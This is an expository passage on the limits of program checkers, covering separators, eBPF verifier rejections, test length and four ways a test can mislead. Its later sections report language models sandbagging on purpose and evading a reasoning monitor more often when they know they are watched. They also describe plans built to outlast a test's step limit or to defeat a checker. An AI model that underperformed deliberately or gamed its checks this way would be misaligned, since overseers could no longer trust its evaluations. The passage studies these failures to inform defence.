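The exchange is worthwhile when the first step makes the second harmless, as making a protected copy does for deletion. It doesn't help with an operation that is harmful whatever comes before it, such as publishing a patient's records. The system that runs the plan has to block such an operation.

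### Admitting enough plans without admitting a bad one

A reviewer rarely needs a correct verdict on every possible plan. Let P be the set of compliant plans and O the set of those the reviewer must admit. A *separator* is a set A that contains everything in O and nothing outside P (O ⊆ A ⊆ P). It can include or leave out any other compliant plan.

Pérez-Acle's fourth theorem is that a gatekeeper that always answers can meet both requirements exactly when some separator is decidable. If the gatekeeper may keep a plan waiting indefinitely, a confirmable separator is enough. This is because the plans that a successful gatekeeper admits form a separator, and a program that decides or confirms a separator can serve as the gatekeeper. For example, suppose the reviewer must admit only two-instruction plans that load a number and return it. A program can recognise these from their text, although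 no program can recognise all compliant plans.

Making some plans optional doesn't always help. If one user's compliant plans are all obligatory and another's are all optional, a separator for the ban would have to recognise every compliant plan the first user might submit, which is impossible.

Simple separators can also exclude many compliant plans. Pérez-Acle tested one that admits a system only if the forbidden operation appears nowhere in it. Across all systems of a simple kind, it admitted 71.9% of the compliant ones with three states and only 47.3% of those with five. It never admitted a violating system. These systems are small enough to classify exactly, so the compliant ones were excluded because the rule is crude, not because undecidability made it unavoidable.

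### The eBPF verifier

Linux uses a separator of this kind. With eBPF, users can load small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a mistake could crash the whole machine. Before a program runs, the eBPF verifier tries to establish that the program uses memory safely and is certain to finish. It rejects any program for which it can't establish both. The verifier tracks the range of values each register (a small storage slot in the processor) might hold, according to *eBPF verifier* in the Linux kernel documentation.

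*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes a safe program that the verifier rejects. The program writes two blocks of data into an 800-byte buffer. The first block is u bytes long, where u is between 0 and 800. The second starts at byte u and is at most 800 − u bytes long, so it always ends by byte 800. But the verifier tracks the second block's start and length separately. Each could be anything from 0 to 800, so the verifier calculates that the block might reach byte 1,600.

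A program can also be too complicated for the verifier to check. According to eBPF Docs, since Linux 5.2 the verifier has inspected at most one million instructions per program, counting an instruction again for each path that reaches it.

A verifier's refusal is weak evidence that a program is unsafe. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) examined 72 changes that developers had made to get programs past the verifier. The original program was safe in every case. The most common change, made in 27 cases, was to split or simplify a program that had exceeded the verifier's limits. One project that needed only two programs had to divide its code into seven.

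Proofs can enlarge the separator. In the buffer example, a 33-step proof of 852 bytes shows that the second block fits, and the kernel only has to check it. Two projects have used this approach to get thousands more safe programs accepted. But Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in the code that checks the proofs, some of which could let forged proofs get unsafe programs accepted. They wrote a replacement checker and proved it correct in Lean.

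Approval is stronger evidence than refusal, but it has limits. *BeePL* (2025) points out that nobody has formally specified what counts as a safe eBPF program, and that the verifier has accepted unsafe ones. So in practice the verifier only approximates a separator.

### Random programs, and programs written to pass

A pass can be strong evidence of safety when nobody is trying to defeat the test. About 1.6% of Pérez-Acle's 2.2 million random programs were unsafe, and tests of 128 steps or more caught all of them. For the longest programs, with 24 instructions, an 8-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, a 16-step test missed 2.9% and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. A 64-step test missed two programs.

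Passing even the 8-step test is some evidence that a program is safe. If 1.6% of 24-instruction programs are unsafe and the test misses 30.2% of those, about 0.5% of the programs that pass are unsafe. The simulation contained roughly 35,000 unsafe programs, so by the 3/n rule a 128-step test probably misses fewer than one in 10,000 unsafe programs of this kind.

The set-up probably helped the tests, because the programs could use only constants from 0 to 7, which made long delays unlikely. Pérez-Acle describes a short plan that counts down from a number d and performs the forbidden operation at step 2d + 3. With d = 7, that is step 17. But someone who knows that the test lasts 128 steps can choose d = 63, which puts the operation at step 129. For a million-step test, d = 500,000 is enough. We learn nothing from a pass if the plan's author chose the delay to outlast the test. An author with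 access to the checker's code has an even stronger option, which is to write a plan that does the opposite of whatever the checker predicts.

### The error that longer tests don't remove

In the same simulation, Pérez-Acle tested the confidentiality rule by running each program for a fixed number of steps with each value of the secret bit and forbidding it if the two published sequences differed. Tests of 128 steps or more again permitted no violating programs. But they still forbade some compliant ones, from 0.03% of those with 4 instructions to 0.37% of those with 22 to 24. Lengthening the test beyond 64 steps didn't reduce this error. The test forbade 5,433 compliant programs at 1,024 steps and 5,434 at 4,096.

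All these programs publish the same endless sequence at different speeds. Suppose a plan publishes a zero every three steps if the bit is 0 and every four steps if it is 1. The two runs have published 40 and 30 zeros after 120 steps, and 4,000 and 3,000 after 12,000 steps. A later cut-off doesn't make the lengths match, although an observer who sees the endless sequence without its timing learns nothing about the bit.

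One could compare the sequences only up to the length of the shorter one. That would clear these plans, but also a plan that reveals the bit by publishing one zero if the bit is 0 and never publishing anything if it is 1. Pérez-Acle does not test this variant. The change would replace one error with another, which is unavoidable because neither compliance with this rule nor violation of it can be confirmed.

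A tester can still learn more from a failure by looking at how the sequences differ. The plan has certainly leaked the bit if the two runs publish different values at the same position, or if one run has stopped and the other has published more. If one sequence is longer but the shorter run hasn't stopped, the result is inconclusive. All of this assumes that the observer can't see the timing. An attacker with a clock could learn the bit from the plan with two speeds.

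### Four ways a test can mislead

The formal model may leave out something the real system has. *Heimdall* (2026) describes nine kinds of bug in programs that the eBPF verifier accepts, one of which leaked about 4 kilobytes of kernel memory to ordinary programs for each file name it processed. *eBPF Security in the Wild* (2026) adds that safety after approval depends on the compiler that translates the program into machine code. The sign of this problem is that the system fails in use but the test still passes when someone repeats it. A tester can look for such gaps earlier by running the same plan in the model and in the real system and comparing the results.

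A bound may be larger than any budget. Calculating it for the actual tolerance and input length will reveal this. The convergence proof, for example, gave a bound of 10^100 observations for one stable window. If the tester runs the test anyway and stops when the money runs out, the result is a timeout, not a pass. Estimates of what is feasible also need checking. Melo and colleagues suggest 2^80 as a tractable amount of time, but a machine that does a billion steps a second would need about 38 million years to do that many.

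The system may recognise the test. Mahran discusses a 2025 experiment in which Li and colleagues instructed language models to underperform while another model monitored their written reasoning and answers. When the models succeeded in underperforming, the monitor approved 2–6% of the attempts if the models didn't know they were being monitored and 16–36% if they did. One sign of recognition is a change in results when the tester removes clues that a test is taking place. In another 2025 experiment, Tice and colleagues deleted a phrase telling the model Mistral Large that its answers were being monitored, and it returned to full performance. They also found that adding random noise to a model's weights raised scores in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark where the model was told to underperform.

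If these checks find nothing, the system may still be hiding something. Mahran proves that no test of behaviour can distinguish a perfect imitation of a weaker system from the weaker system itself. Adding noise avoids this limit because it changes the system. The evaluator can also check the system's output for consistency with a source the system can't influence, such as a log it can't write to. The system can then hide only differences that the log doesn't record.

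Finally, if a developer repairs a checker and it then passes a test on the old witness plan, the pass shows only that the repair covers that plan. The developer can spot this problem by checking whether the plan still contains the previous version of the checker, and can fix it by building a new plan from the repaired code.

### Do worst-case results matter for real systems?

A common objection is that these theorems concern every possible program, while developers build only particular ones. In support of it, Melo and colleagues propose building AI systems from components with proven properties, combining them in ways that preserve those properties, and forcing every run to end after a fixed number of steps. A filter can then check each output and replace any unacceptable one with a harmless default. The system's outputs meet the filter's criteria by construction, so nobody has to analyse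 an arbitrary program. The random programs also support the objection, since a fairly short test caught all the unsafe ones.

The main reply is that an author, or a search process, can select for rare cases. The countdown plan needs only a few instructions and no access to the checker's code, so an AI agent that learns from the checker's verdicts might find one by trial and error. Restricting the systems also has a drawback, as the rejected eBPF programs show. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee about single outputs may not hold when someone runs a model in a loop as an agent, because the loop may never end and the judge checks only one output at a time. They would add a counter that stops the loop, but someone would still have to write a judge that detects harm spread over many outputs.

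The objection is right about frequency, because a worst-case theorem gives no failure rate. It is strongest when authors have no reason to defeat the checker. Jia and colleagues note that eBPF's safety rules aim to catch mistakes by trusted administrators rather than attacks, so a random sample of real programs is a more informative test of that verifier than a plan built from its code. The reply is stronger when the author gains from getting a bad plan approved or learns from the verdicts. A reviewer of AI-written code may face both situations, and so needs both a failure rate on ordinary submissions and the outcome of a serious attempt to defeat the checker.

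### How to read each result

In the table, a pass means that the test found no fault, or that the system or plan met the requirement.

| Kind of proof | Product | Cost | Meaning of a pass | Meaning of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reference | A plan built from the checker's code | A run of the checker and a run of the plan | If the checker always answers, a mistake in the set-up, such as an old version of the code | If the checker approved the plan, it is unsound; if it refused, it is only incomplete |
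| Counting | A sample size | The draws | The failure rate on similar inputs is probably below about 3/n | The system fails on this input; one case says little about how often |
| Constructive proof, or classical proof of a checkable claim | A program that computes a witness | Formalising the proof; the program may be slow | An assumption of the theorem doesn't hold for this checker, or the set-up is wrong | The checker errs on this witness |
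| Convergence | A bound on when a stable window occurs | Observations up to the bound, which may be far too many | The value was stable in that window; later ones may differ | If no window occurs by the bound, an assumption of the theorem is false |
| Hardness assumption | A refuter for a given efficient algorithm | Polynomial time, which may still be long | The assumption may be false, or the refuter may fail at this input length | The algorithm errs on at least one of the inputs returned |
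| Comparison of what two systems can distinguish | An echo test | Sending every input | The system makes every distinction the evaluator makes, and perhaps more | A distinction is missing, if the system passes whenever it can |
| Characterisation by finite records | A rule that a visible action satisfies | Running the plan until it acts, with no time limit | The plan complies, whatever it does later | If the action hasn't occurred yet, nothing; if something ruled it out, a violation |
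| Separator | A checkable set of plans to admit | Refusing some compliant plans | The plan has the properties that the set guarantees | The plan is outside the set, but may be safe |
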